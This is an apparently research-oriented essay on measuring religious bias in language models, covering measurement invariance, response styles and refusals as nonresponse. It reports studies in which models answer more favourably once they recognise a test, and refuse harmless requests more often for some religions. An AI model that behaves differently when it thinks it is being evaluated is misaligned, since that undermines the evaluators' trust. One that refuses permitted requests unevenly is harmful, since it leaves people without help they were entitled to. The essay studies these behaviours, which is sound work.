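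Kadous and Olsen regard this improvement as a measure of omissive bias. It could equally show that models respond properly when given a user's religion, since a reply that follows Islamic teaching is not obviously better for a stranger who may be Hindu or an atheist. Wingate calls the lack of context in the consortium's own test a "very severe limitation" and compares it to asking for help from a librarian who knows nothing about you. The researchers accepted this limitation so that others could reproduce the test.

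A reply can also mention a religion without saying anything useful about it. Michael Graham, who founded a benchmark of AI answers about Christianity, criticised replies that give each religion 75 to 125 words as "the illusion of religious literacy without the reality" (quoted in Wadsworth 2026, *AI and Benchmarks*, a report on an interfaith webinar). Such a reply would get the top score on the measure used by Wingate and colleagues, who note that it records whether religion appears, not how well a model discusses it.

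### Religion compared with no religion

Wingate and colleagues compare answers that mention any religion with answers that mention none, so a model that recommended Buddhist practice in every reply and never mentioned Islam or Judaism would get a perfect score. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* points out that the researchers did not check whether Pagan, Indigenous, Hindu or Buddhist traditions appeared fairly, or at all.

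The 4,050 replies contain far too few mentions of individual faiths to show whether a particular model mentions Christianity more readily than Hinduism. Only 8.4% of the replies mention religion, which is about 340 in total or roughly 13 per model, and some of those refer to prayer or spirituality without naming a faith.

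## Whether a question measures the same thing for every religion

All the methods described so far compare religions, whether by ratings, refusals, encouragement or mentions. These comparisons are fair only if the question measures the same thing for each religion. If a model disagrees with the statement "I would encourage an interested friend to join the Druze", the answer could reflect an unfavourable attitude, or only the fact that the Druze accept no converts. Survey researchers would say that this item lacks measurement invariance. They have developed tests for measurement invariance, mainly to compare people in different countries.

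### How one item can create a gap

The formula that relates an item's score to an attitude needs one addition, a subscript for the group. For item j and religion g, it is

X_jg = α_jg + λ_jg ξ_g + ε_jg

As before, X_jg is the score, λ_jg is the loading and ε_jg is random error. The attitude toward religion g is ξ_g, and the intercept, α_jg, is the score the item would get if that attitude were zero. In surveys of people, g usually stands for the respondents' group, but in an audit of a model it stands for the target religion (the religion a question is about). The same model answers the questions about every religion.

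Scores are comparable between religions if α and λ are the same for every religion g. In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith gave a stricter definition, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), which requires the whole distribution F of answers X to be the same in every group g at a given attitude ξ.

Suppose a model's attitude is 3 toward both Methodists and the Druze, and a tester measures it with three items. Every loading is 0.8 and every intercept is 0.6, except that the item about joining the religion has an intercept of −0.6 for the Druze.

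| Item | Methodists | Druze |
|---|---|---|
| Most of them are honest | 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 | 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 |
| They make good neighbours | 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 | 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 |
| I would encourage an interested friend to join | 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0 | −0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Scale mean | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The tester would report a gap of 0.4 points even though the attitudes do not differ. When the loadings are equal, the gap between two scale means is the loading times the difference in attitude, plus the average difference in intercepts. Here that is 0.8 × 0 + (0 + 0 + 1.2)/3 = 0.4. Asking each question a thousand more times would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer, because the difference in intercepts is not random error.

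### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before. The table follows the account in *Religious involvement across Europe* (Remizova, Davidov and Rudnev, 2023).

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the construct | The direction of its relationships with other variables |
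| Metric | The loadings as well | The strength of those relationships |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

An item about the honesty of a religion's leaders could fail at the configural level. It might help measure warmth toward Catholicism, but atheism has no clergy, so a model's answer about atheist leaders would have little to do with its attitude to atheists.

A failure at the metric level is harder to notice. Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.6 for one religion, and a loading of 0.4 and an intercept of 1.8 for another. If the model's attitude to both religions is 3, both get a score of 3.0. If it is 4, the scores are 3.8 and 3.4, and if it is 2, they are 2.2 and 2.6. A model that is warm to both religions would therefore seem to favor the first, and a model that is cold to both would seem to favor the second. The joining item in the first example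 has equal loadings and fails only at the scalar level, but that is enough to make a comparison of averages misleading.

The usual test is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher fits the formula to the answers of all the groups, first with every loading and intercept free to differ, then with the loadings forced to be equal, and finally with the intercepts forced to be equal as well. Each restriction makes the fit worse, so the researcher has to decide how much worse is acceptable. Remizova and colleagues accept a restriction if the comparative fit index falls by less than 0.01 and the root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, rises by less than 0.015. Many questionnaires about religious groups have only three items, and a scale that short always fits perfectly at the first, configural step, so this method cannot test whether its items belong together.

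### What the name of a religion stands for

Items that mention a religion can be about its believers ("Muslims make good neighbours"), its doctrine ("The Quran is the word of God"), its institutions ("The Vatican has too much influence") or religiosity, meaning how devout someone is ("People who pray every day are narrow-minded"). Someone may feel warmly about one of these and coldly about another. A tester can avoid mixing them by reading the items carefully, but even a plain question about believers can measure attitudes toward something different for each religion.

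Surveys often measure tolerance by asking people how they would feel if their child married a member of some group. The political scientist Samara Klar and colleagues found that opposition to a spouse from a particular party fell sharply if the spouse rarely talked about politics, so part of the opposition was a distaste for politics. Pew Research Center's *What a survey experiment tells us about measuring religious tolerance in Australia* describes a test of whether questions about religion have the same problem. Pew randomly divided 2,021 Australian adults into three groups and asked each group about a Muslim, a Jew and a Christian in random order. One group heard only the religion, one heard "practicing" before it and one heard "nonpracticing". The table shows the percentage who would be unhappy with the marriage.

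| Child's spouse | Religion only | Practising | Non-practising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 32 | 33 | 16 |
| Jew | 14 | 19 | 7 |
| Christian | 6 | 9 | 7 |

When the question named only the person's religion, unhappiness about a Muslim was 26 points higher than about a Christian. When it described both as non-practising, the gap was 9 points. So about two-thirds of the apparent hostility to Muslims depended on assuming the Muslim was observant, but the remaining 9 points are still a real difference between religions.

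Respondents did not assume the same level of practice for every religion. Among the 840 Christian respondents, 13% would be unhappy about "a Jew", close to the 11% for a non-practising Jew and well below the 22% for a practising one. But they answered about "a Muslim" much as they did about a practising Muslim. In a survey that named both groups without mentioning practice, they would in effect have been comparing a non-practising Jew with a practising Muslim. Pew's researchers caution that the results may not carry over to other countries.

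Helbling and Traunmüller (2018), in *What is Islamophobia?*, varied more features at once. In June 2015, a British panel survey of almost 4,500 people described one group to each respondent. The group wanted to hold public rallies for better recognition of its interests. Its members were native Britons or immigrants from Nigeria or Bulgaria, Muslim or Christian, and non-practising, devout or radical, which makes 18 combinations. The survey defined devout people as those who regularly pray and attend a church or mosque, and radicals as those who think there is only one interpretation of their scripture and that it matters more than British law. Respondents rated the group on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, and Helbling and Traunmüller analysed the answers of those who identified as White British.

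The table shows the average rating of Muslims minus that of Christians.

| Group described | Non-practising | Devout | Radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Britons | −3.8 | −2.8 | −11.0 |
| Immigrants | +4.2 | −6.7 | −7.9 |

The first two differences for native Britons could be due to chance. Non-practising Muslim immigrants were slightly more popular than their Christian counterparts, but devout Muslim immigrants were nearly seven points less popular than devout Christian ones. Religiosity made a larger difference than religion. Radical Christians born in Britain scored about 11 points lower than devout Muslim immigrants. Helbling and Traunmüller conclude that people mainly reject fundamentalism and do not view Muslims as such more negatively. The gap between devout immigrants fits this conclusion less well, because the Muslims and Christians were described in the same way. Mentioning rallies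 probably also lowered all the ratings, which averaged only 38.

Respondents also reacted to different features depending on their politics. Left-leaning people rated Muslims 9.7 points higher than right-leaning people did, but rated radical groups of either religion 9.5 points lower. Several studies have found that language models' answers lean left. A model with the same pattern could rate Muslims low because its training text associates Islam with strict observance, and a tester who asked only about "Muslims" would record this as hostility to Muslims.

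### How often invariance fails among people

Invariance is hard to achieve even with established questions and large samples. Remizova and colleagues studied the European Social Survey, which has included the same three questions about religious involvement every two years since 2002: how religious people are, how often they attend services and how often they pray. They used the nine rounds up to 2018, which had 437,990 respondents in total and covered 22 to 32 countries each.

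The scale failed the strict tests every time. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the comparative fit index by 0.10 to 0.15, at least ten times the accepted limit. Attendance was the least comparable item. Its loading differed from the common value in 46% of countries on average, compared with 19% for prayer. In Turkey, attendance was hardly related to the other two items. Under Islamic norms, men are expected to go to the mosque on Fridays and women may pray at home, so a devout Muslim woman who never attends gets a low score on an item designed with churches in mind. The item is biased against her, as the question about joining is against the Druze.

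Remizova and colleagues then tried a more lenient method called alignment. It estimates each country's loadings and intercepts separately, then chooses the countries' averages and spreads to make the remaining differences in loadings and intercepts as small as possible overall. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the scale as approximately invariant if no more than 25% of the loadings and intercepts differed, but 42% to 51% did, depending on the round.

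They nevertheless conclude that researchers can compare the aligned averages. To test this, they simulated answers from the estimated values and checked whether alignment recovered the averages they had put in. With 500 or more people per country, the correlation between the true and recovered averages was at least 0.99. With 100 people it was between 0.96 and 0.98, below the standard they had set. The simulations show that the method works if the estimated loadings and intercepts are right, but they cannot show whether those estimates are right.

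### Whether strict tests are necessary

Survey researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that the problem is overstated and arises largely from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. If nearly everyone in a country gives religion the highest score for importance, the answers hardly vary, so they cannot rise and fall with the answers to other questions. The estimated loading will be low even if people there understand the question the same way as people elsewhere. *Against the Mainstream*, a 2023 rejoinder by Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, offers a mathematical proof that differences between group averages produce such failures on their own.

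Factor analysis assumes that a single attitude causes the answers to all the items, so the items should correlate. Statisticians call a measure of this kind reflective. A formative measure is a total of separate parts that need not correlate. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of alcohol consumption. A survey can add up the beer and wine people drink whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine. Welzel and colleagues think that many measures of values are formative, and that researchers should judge them by whether they predict other things as theory expects. They also argue that errors in individual answers cancel out in a country's average.

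Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject this in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They argue that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative and ignore how hard it is to validate a formative measure. They also argue that ignoring failures of invariance can seriously distort a study's conclusions. One of the co-authors, Davidov, was also among the researchers who found the aligned averages for religious involvement usable, so defenders of invariance testing do not necessarily demand that every loading and intercept be identical.

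Other papers take positions in between. Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree that a narrow application of factor analysis can mislead, but use simulations and real data to show that biased scores can still correlate with other variables as theory predicts. For example, if a model's ratings of 14 religions closely tracked an opinion poll, rating one small religion 0.4 points too low would barely change the correlation. *The mismeasure of comparability* also questions whether correlations between countries' scores and outside indices can replace the tests, though it supports using the tests less as a gatekeeper.

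Bratt compared simple averages of survey items with scores that allowed for failures of invariance, using questions about social and political trust answered by 546,954 people in 39 countries. The two were practically indistinguishable, although simple averages can make the uncertainty look too small. This is good evidence that failures of invariance sometimes have a negligible effect. However, Bratt states that the result depends on the data, and questions about trust in parliament may be more comparable across countries than questions about attending services.

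For an audit of religious bias, the case for strictness seems stronger. Averaging removes errors that vary from answer to answer, but an unsuitable item shifts every answer about a religion in the same direction. Comparisons of countries also often involve large differences, while the gaps between religions in a model's ratings may be a few tenths of a point, and one unsuitable item can produce a gap of that size. Psychologists first demanded strict invariance for tests that select students and employees, because an unfair item could deny someone a place. An auditor who accuses a company of treating Muslims worse than Jews is also making a claim about fairness.

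Welzel and colleagues' argument about fixed end points still applies. If a model gives every religion the top score, the items cannot correlate, and a failed test would not show whether the items suit each religion. Their distinction between formative and reflective measures is also useful. An overall index of unequal treatment that combines warmth, refusals and omissions would be formative, since the three need not rise and fall together. Items meant to measure warmth alone form a reflective measure, which needs the checks.

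### Too few models for the standard tests

Factor analysis needs many respondents whose attitudes vary, and counting each model as one respondent gives too few. The conversion study had 20 models and the study of omissions had 27, whereas even 100 people per country were too few for alignment in the simulations by Remizova and colleagues. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) discuss the problem in *GYROval*, which gave 20 models a test of cultural values. Statisticians usually want about 50 independent units. With 11 to 20, a statistical test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 8% to 12% of the time.

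Repeating the questions does not solve this. Didenko and colleagues put 225 scenarios to most of the models 30 times each at temperature 0, where the answers hardly change. If they had treated each model's 6,750 answers as independent, their standard errors would have been about 5.5 times too small. Pooling different models also assumes that the items work the same way in all of them. Sühr and colleagues argue that this may not hold, because developers give models different amounts of further training on different data.

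Comparing religions within a single model avoids the pooling, and the tester can reword the questions freely. It would be easy to put Pew's three versions of the marriage question to a model. If its answer for "a Muslim" matched its answer for a practising Muslim, but its answer for "a Jew" matched its answer for a non-practising Jew, the tester would know that the names alone were not comparable and could state the level of practice every time. Atheists would need a separate comparison, because "a practising atheist" means very little.

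### Items that do not fit the pattern

A simpler check replaces factor analysis. The tester puts every item to the model for every religion, averages the answers over several wordings, and splits each average into four parts:

X_jg = μ + a_j + b_g + c_jg

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is how readily the model agrees with item j whatever the religion, and b_g is how far religion g generally scores above or below the others. The item-by-religion interaction, c_jg, is how unusually high or low item j scores for religion g after the other terms are accounted for. If the items have equal loadings and scalar invariance holds, all the interactions are zero apart from random error.

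In the example of the Methodists and the Druze, the gaps on the three items are 0, 0 and 1.2, so the item on joining behaves differently. The average gap is 0.4 but the median gap is 0. The pattern will be less clear in real data. If one item has a loading of 0.8 and another of 0.4, a true difference of one point in attitude gives gaps of 0.8 and 0.4, and this difference between the gaps also counts as an interaction. Gaps that differ in size but point the same way are therefore less worrying than a single item that points the other way or accounts for the whole difference. A tester with ten items and 14 religions has 140 interactions to examine, and about seven would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

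This check can find only items that differ from the rest. Suppose all three items had been about joining, marrying into or recruiting for a religion. The Druze might have scored 1.2 points lower on each, with no interaction, and the tester would have seen what looked like a consistent, well-measured dislike of the Druze. If two of the three items had been about joining, the one good item would have looked like the exception when compared with the median. Factor analysis has the same weakness, because it also identifies a bad item by comparing it with the others.

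### Allowing for small differences

No set of items will be perfectly invariant for 14 religions, so a tester needs to decide how much difference is acceptable. Alignment does this statistically for large surveys. For a single model, simple arithmetic can put a useful bound on the error. If the loadings are equal and no item's intercept differs by more than 0.2 points between two religions, the gap between their scale means can be off by at most 0.2 points. A measured gap of 0.5 would then imply a real difference of at least 0.3 points, while a gap of 0.15 could be entirely due to the items. The tester has to set the limit before seeing the results and justify it with evidence other than those ratings.

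Another check is to leave out one item at a time and recalculate the gap. For the Methodists and the Druze, leaving out either of the first two items gives a gap of 0.6, and leaving out the item on joining gives a gap of 0, so any conclusion about the gap applies only to joining.

The tester can report this item separately instead of deleting it, so that a model's reluctance to recommend a religion is recorded but not counted as a lack of warmth. That reluctance could be what an auditor wants to know about, as with the Jehovah's Witnesses, who do seek converts and whom most models advised people not to join. Deleting every problematic item can also weaken the measure. Höllinger and Eder (2016), in *Functional equivalence and validity of religiousness indicators in cross-cultural comparative surveys*, warn that researchers who insist on equivalence often end up with a few items that apply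 everywhere but no longer cover the construct.

### Review by members of each faith

Statistics cannot detect an error that all the items share, so people who know the religions have to read the items. Höllinger and Eder reached a similar conclusion from surveys of religiosity in nine countries, including the United States, Turkey and Japan. They compared the wording of questions on affiliation, prayer and attendance in different languages, and found that asking everyone the same question was problematic for some core items. They conclude that questionnaires based on a Western concept of religion give biased results when researchers use them worldwide. In East Asia, for example, religious and secular rites are so closely connected that some scholars doubt whether religion is a separate sphere of life there.

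Höllinger and Eder favour having representatives of every culture work on the questionnaire together as equals, with professional translators. They also discuss cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they understood a question. These interviews are expensive and cover few people, but they have prevented errors in earlier surveys. For an audit of a model, the reviewers would be members of each target religion, along with atheists and agnostics if the audit covers them. Each religion needs several reviewers, because an Orthodox and a Reform Jew may read the same statement differently.

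Reviewers could answer three questions about every item. Does it apply to your religion? Is it about the people, the teachings, an institution or how devout someone is? Could a person who respects your religion still disagree with it? The last question would reveal the problem with the item on joining, since a Druze reviewer would also disagree with that item. The tester should publish the answers and how often reviewers agreed. Three experts screened the scenarios for *GYROval*, but Didenko and colleagues released neither the detailed criteria nor a measure of agreement, so readers can't judge how strict the screening was.

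Members of each faith could also answer the items themselves. If Druze respondents rated their community 4.5 for honesty and 4.4 for neighbourliness but gave the item on joining 1.5, while Methodists gave their own church more than 4 on all three, the low score would come from a rule of the religion. People tend to think well of their own group, so the level of these ratings would not be a fair standard for a model, but the differences between items would still show which to leave out of the average.

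## How much of a gap between religions is response style

A model's response style, such as a tendency to agree with most statements or to pick the first option, can create a gap between two religions even when every item means the same for both. Reviewers from each faith can find items that do not suit their religion, but they cannot detect a model's response style by reading the items.

### The main response styles

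Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% among people. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle. Respondents may also favour an option because of its place in the list or its label, such as "A". Socially desirable responding means giving the answer that makes the best impression.

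Current models have these habits to very different degrees. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer as Lithuanian employees, the models were slightly more inclined to agree than the employees, by 0.24 standard deviations on average, but the figure ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. On average, the models also chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than the employees did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose an end of the scale in 27% of their answers, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 2.4%. A model that mostly answers near the middle of the scale will show smaller gaps between religions than a poll does, even if it ranks them in the same order.

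The layout of a question can also change the answers. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over four options. It chose A 35% of the time and D 16%. GPT-3.5 preferred C. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the answer options in survey questions moved the average answer of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Larger models may be less sensitive to order, but the gaps between religions that an auditor is looking for may be much smaller than this shift.

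The choice between a yes-or-no question and a rating can change how much support a model expresses. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 210 statements about values, on topics such as religious freedom, and told them to answer as particular people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers supported the statement, compared with 60.7% when the models had to answer yes or no. A tester should therefore not compare a yes-or-no result for one religion with a rating for another.

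### Separating attitude from habit

Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items together make it possible to tell a habit of agreeing from a real attitude. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's level of the trait, b_i is the response bias and ε_ij is random error. The key, k_j, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas the bias pushes them all the same way. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R is the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before any rescoring, then apart from random error

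F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 post-trained models, counting each as one respondent. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models took 29 instruments: the five scales of a 300-item personality inventory, and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk taking, such as choosing between lotteries. Each item began a new conversation. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on the personality inventory and 1,507 people on the risk instruments.

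They then checked the correlation between F and R across respondents. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree, because F and R are then high in the same respondents.

| Personality trait | Correlation of F and R, models | Correlation of F and R, people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
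| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

Under the equation, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. For extraversion in models, this is (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, the share is 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but leaving them out only reduces the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

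Some models agreed too much and others too little, so the bias is probably not just a result of training models to please users. Larger open models were slightly less biased than small ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still more biased than people on most traits.

Response bias also explains why a questionnaire can look reliable when a model takes it. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96. On instruments with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items were almost unrelated. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of the answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people.

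The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models, so it does not mean that style causes most of a gap between religions within one model. A model that adds 0.6 points to every answer differs from other models but treats every religion the same. The share also depends on how much the models differ in the trait. If all the models had the same personality, response bias would account for 100% of the systematic differences, however small the bias was. Meyer and colleagues also did not test attitudes to groups of people.

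### The same calculation for two religions

A tester can use the same formulas to compare one model's answers about different religions, where θ is the model's attitude toward a religion and b is its bias when answering about that religion. Suppose the items use a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. The forward-keyed items are compliments, such as "Most of them are honest", and the reverse-keyed items are criticisms, such as "Most of them are selfish".

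| | Religion A | Religion B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on forward-keyed items (F) | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Mean on reverse-keyed items (R) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Attitude, 3 + (F − R)/2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Response bias, (F + R)/2 − 3 | +0.6 | 0 |

The model agrees more with both compliments and criticisms of religion A. A tester who used only the compliments would therefore report that the model rates religion A 0.6 points higher, while one who used only the criticisms would report the opposite. The model's attitudes toward the two religions are equal, so the whole gap is response style.

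The gap on forward-keyed items is the difference in attitude plus the difference in bias, and the gap on reverse-keyed items, after rescoring, is the difference in attitude minus the difference in bias. If the gaps were 0.6 and 0.2 points, the attitudes would differ by 0.4 and the biases by 0.2, so a third of the forward-keyed gap would be response style.

The calculation assumes that the compliments and criticisms mirror each other, and statements about religious groups often don't. Suppose a model has learned in post-training to reject any insult to a group but agrees only mildly with praise, so that it averages 1.0 on the criticisms and 3.5 on the compliments. The formulas give an attitude of 4.25 and a bias of −0.75, although the model has no general habit of disagreeing. If it responds this way for every religion, the error cancels when religions are compared. But if developers trained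 it more thoroughly on insults to Jews and Muslims than on insults to Jains, it will appear to have a warmer attitude to Jews and Muslims.

A difference in response bias can also be worth reporting in its own right. A model might disagree with every generalisation about Muslims, favourable or unfavourable, and agree with both sorts about Mormons. Its estimated attitudes to the two groups could be equal, but it would be more careful about stereotyping Muslims than Mormons.

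### When a habit cancels and when it does not

If a response habit adds the same amount to a model's score for every religion, subtracting one religion's score from another removes it. *Machine individuality* (2026) makes a similar distinction in 74.9 million ratings that ten open models gave to more than 100,000 words. It separates a model's constant offset, which affects all its ratings equally, from its unusual ratings of particular words. If the words were names of religions, the unusual ratings would include both real differences in attitude and any habit that varies with the religion.

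Even a constant response style can distort a gap if the answers reach the end of the scale. Suppose a model's attitude on a 1-to-5 scale is 4.8 toward Catholics and 4.4 toward Sikhs, and it adds 0.6 points to every answer. On forward-keyed items it would score 5.4 and 5.0, but the scale stops at 5, so the gap disappears. Balancing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items recovers only half of it. The reverse-keyed means are 6 − 4.8 + 0.6 = 1.8 and 6 − 4.4 + 0.6 = 2.2. Subtracting these from 6 and averaging the results with the forward-keyed means gives estimated attitudes of 4.6 and 4.4, a gap of 0.2 points instead of 0.4.

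Midpoint responding is harder to detect. Suppose a model has an attitude of 4.6 toward both Methodists and Muslims, but its answers about Muslims are only half as far from the midpoint as that attitude implies, because it treats the subject as sensitive. F is then 4.6 and R is 1.4 for Methodists, while F is 3.8 and R is 2.2 for Muslims. The estimated bias is zero for both religions, so balanced items don't reveal the problem, but the estimated attitudes are 4.6 and 3.8. The 0.8-point gap comes from caution, though it looks like a less favorable attitude toward Muslims.

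Removing the middle option can help explain a model's neutral answers. If the model then mostly chooses "agree" for compliments about Muslims, its neutral answers probably reflected caution. If it agrees and disagrees about equally often, it may have no clear leaning. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can automatically remove the middle option, reverse the options or change their labels.

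### Why one correction does not fit every model

Pollsters know roughly how various wordings affect people, so a tester might hope to apply the same adjustments to models. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found that this would not work. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew surveys, each with an original and a modified version. Some modifications are known to change people's answers:

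- rewording the question to invite agreement
- swapping "forbid" and "not allow"
- reversing the order of the options
- adding "don't know"
- removing the middle option

Other modifications were typos and scrambled letters, which do not affect people's answers. Nine models, mostly from Meta's Llama 2 family, answered each question 50 times. None matched the human pattern for all five biases, and all changed their answers significantly in response to some of the typos. Models trained on human feedback reacted less than base models to the rewordings but more to the typos.

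Braun argued that Tjuatja and colleagues had tested acquiescence with ambiguous questions, such as "Wouldn't you agree that...?", and ran a larger test with 37,975 question variations. Five models classified passages from legal texts in English, German and Polish. For example, a neutral question asked whether a clause was valid or void, and other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that it is valid?" or "Do you disagree that it is valid?" In English, the models gave the second answer ("void" or "no") 31% to 203% more often when the neutral question became a yes-or-no question. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they had chosen the second answer to the neutral question, although "no" now meant that the clause was valid. Braun concluded that the models leaned toward the word "no" in English, but found no clear pattern in German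 or Polish.

The apparent shift toward "no" in Braun's counts may come partly from a preference for the first option in the neutral question. That question always listed the same option first, and most of the models chose it very often. The answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" can be checked without the neutral question. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of the two, so half of all the answers should be "no". In English, GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time, but four of the models said it only 35% to 40% of the time, so by this test those four leaned toward "yes".

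Newer evidence suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Most of the models preferred one answer regardless of the logic, some strongly favouring "yes" and others "no".

A common way to look for such a preference is to ask the opposite question as well. A tester might ask whether a model approves of a new mosque, and then whether it opposes the mosque. If the model answers "no" both times, it is biased, but the cause is unclear. It might favor the word "no", favor the second option, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes by varying the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral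 labels such as A and B. Ten recent models in 23 configurations answered questions about moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials.

Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a bias of −0.91 on the ordinary yes-or-no test, of which −0.70 came from the answer's wording and −0.21 from its position. It had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on the ordinary test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. A pull toward the word "no" may have hidden this bias in the ordinary test. An auditor who checks a model with one pair of opposite yes-or-no questions about a religion could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no response bias.

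### Answers that make a good impression

Balanced items cannot remove socially desirable responding, because it produces the same answers as a real attitude. A model biased toward answers that seem tolerant will agree with a compliment about Hindus and disagree with a criticism, as a model with a warm attitude would. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about personality, and their method counts such answers as part of the trait. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* lists religion among the sensitive topics on which this bias is a particular problem.

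*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) measured social desirability bias by changing how many questions a model saw at once. Models answered a 100-question personality survey in batches of 1 to 20 questions, each in a new conversation. With 20 questions at a time, GPT-4 described itself as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic than with one at a time. The average change was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize a personality survey from only five questions with more than 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once.

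When Salecha and colleagues reverse-coded all the items, the change in GPT-4's answers fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. They conclude that acquiescence cannot explain the whole effect. The models they tested are several generations old, but the method is easy to apply to religion. A tester could ask about Muslims alone in one conversation, and about Muslims, Jews, Hindus and atheists together in another. If the ratings are more equal when the four groups appear together, the model may be responding to an obvious test of fairness, or seeing several groups may make it apply the same standard to each. The tester would therefore still need to check how it treats people in ordinary requests.

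Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried a remedy from personality testing. They told nine models to answer a questionnaire honestly and then to make the best possible impression, and measured how far the scores moved. With ordinary ratings, the scores moved a lot. When the models instead had to choose which of two almost equally flattering statements about different traits was more accurate, the scores moved much less and still mostly reflected the personality profiles that the models had been given to act out.

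A tester could pair equally flattering statements about Sikhs and Baptists and have the model choose between them. Simple scoring would only show which group the model prefers, because every point for one group is a point lost by the other. A model hostile to both would score the same as one warm to both. Okada and colleagues solve this problem for personality with a statistical model of the choices, but a version for religion would need new items and ratings of how flattering each one is.

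### Refusals as missing answers

A refusal is a form of nonresponse, which biases an average when the missing answers would have differed from the rest. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that language models refuse harmless requests at different rates for different religions. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested hostile requests, such as writing an essay against hiring members of a group. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B 800 request templates, varying the target group. All three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Refusal rates were also low for Christians and atheists.

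A higher refusal rate is not always worse treatment, because refusing a hostile request protects the group, while refusing a harmless one withholds help. In a survey, it mainly means that the tester has fewer answers about some religions than about others. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times to rate each of two religions on a five-point scale. If it answered every time, the model would give each religion sixty 4s and forty 2s. But it refuses 30 of the 40 times it would have given religion B a 2.

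| | Religion A | Religion B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers of 2 | 40 | 10 |
| Refusals | 0 | 30 |
| Mean of the answers given | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Mean if every refusal counts as 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
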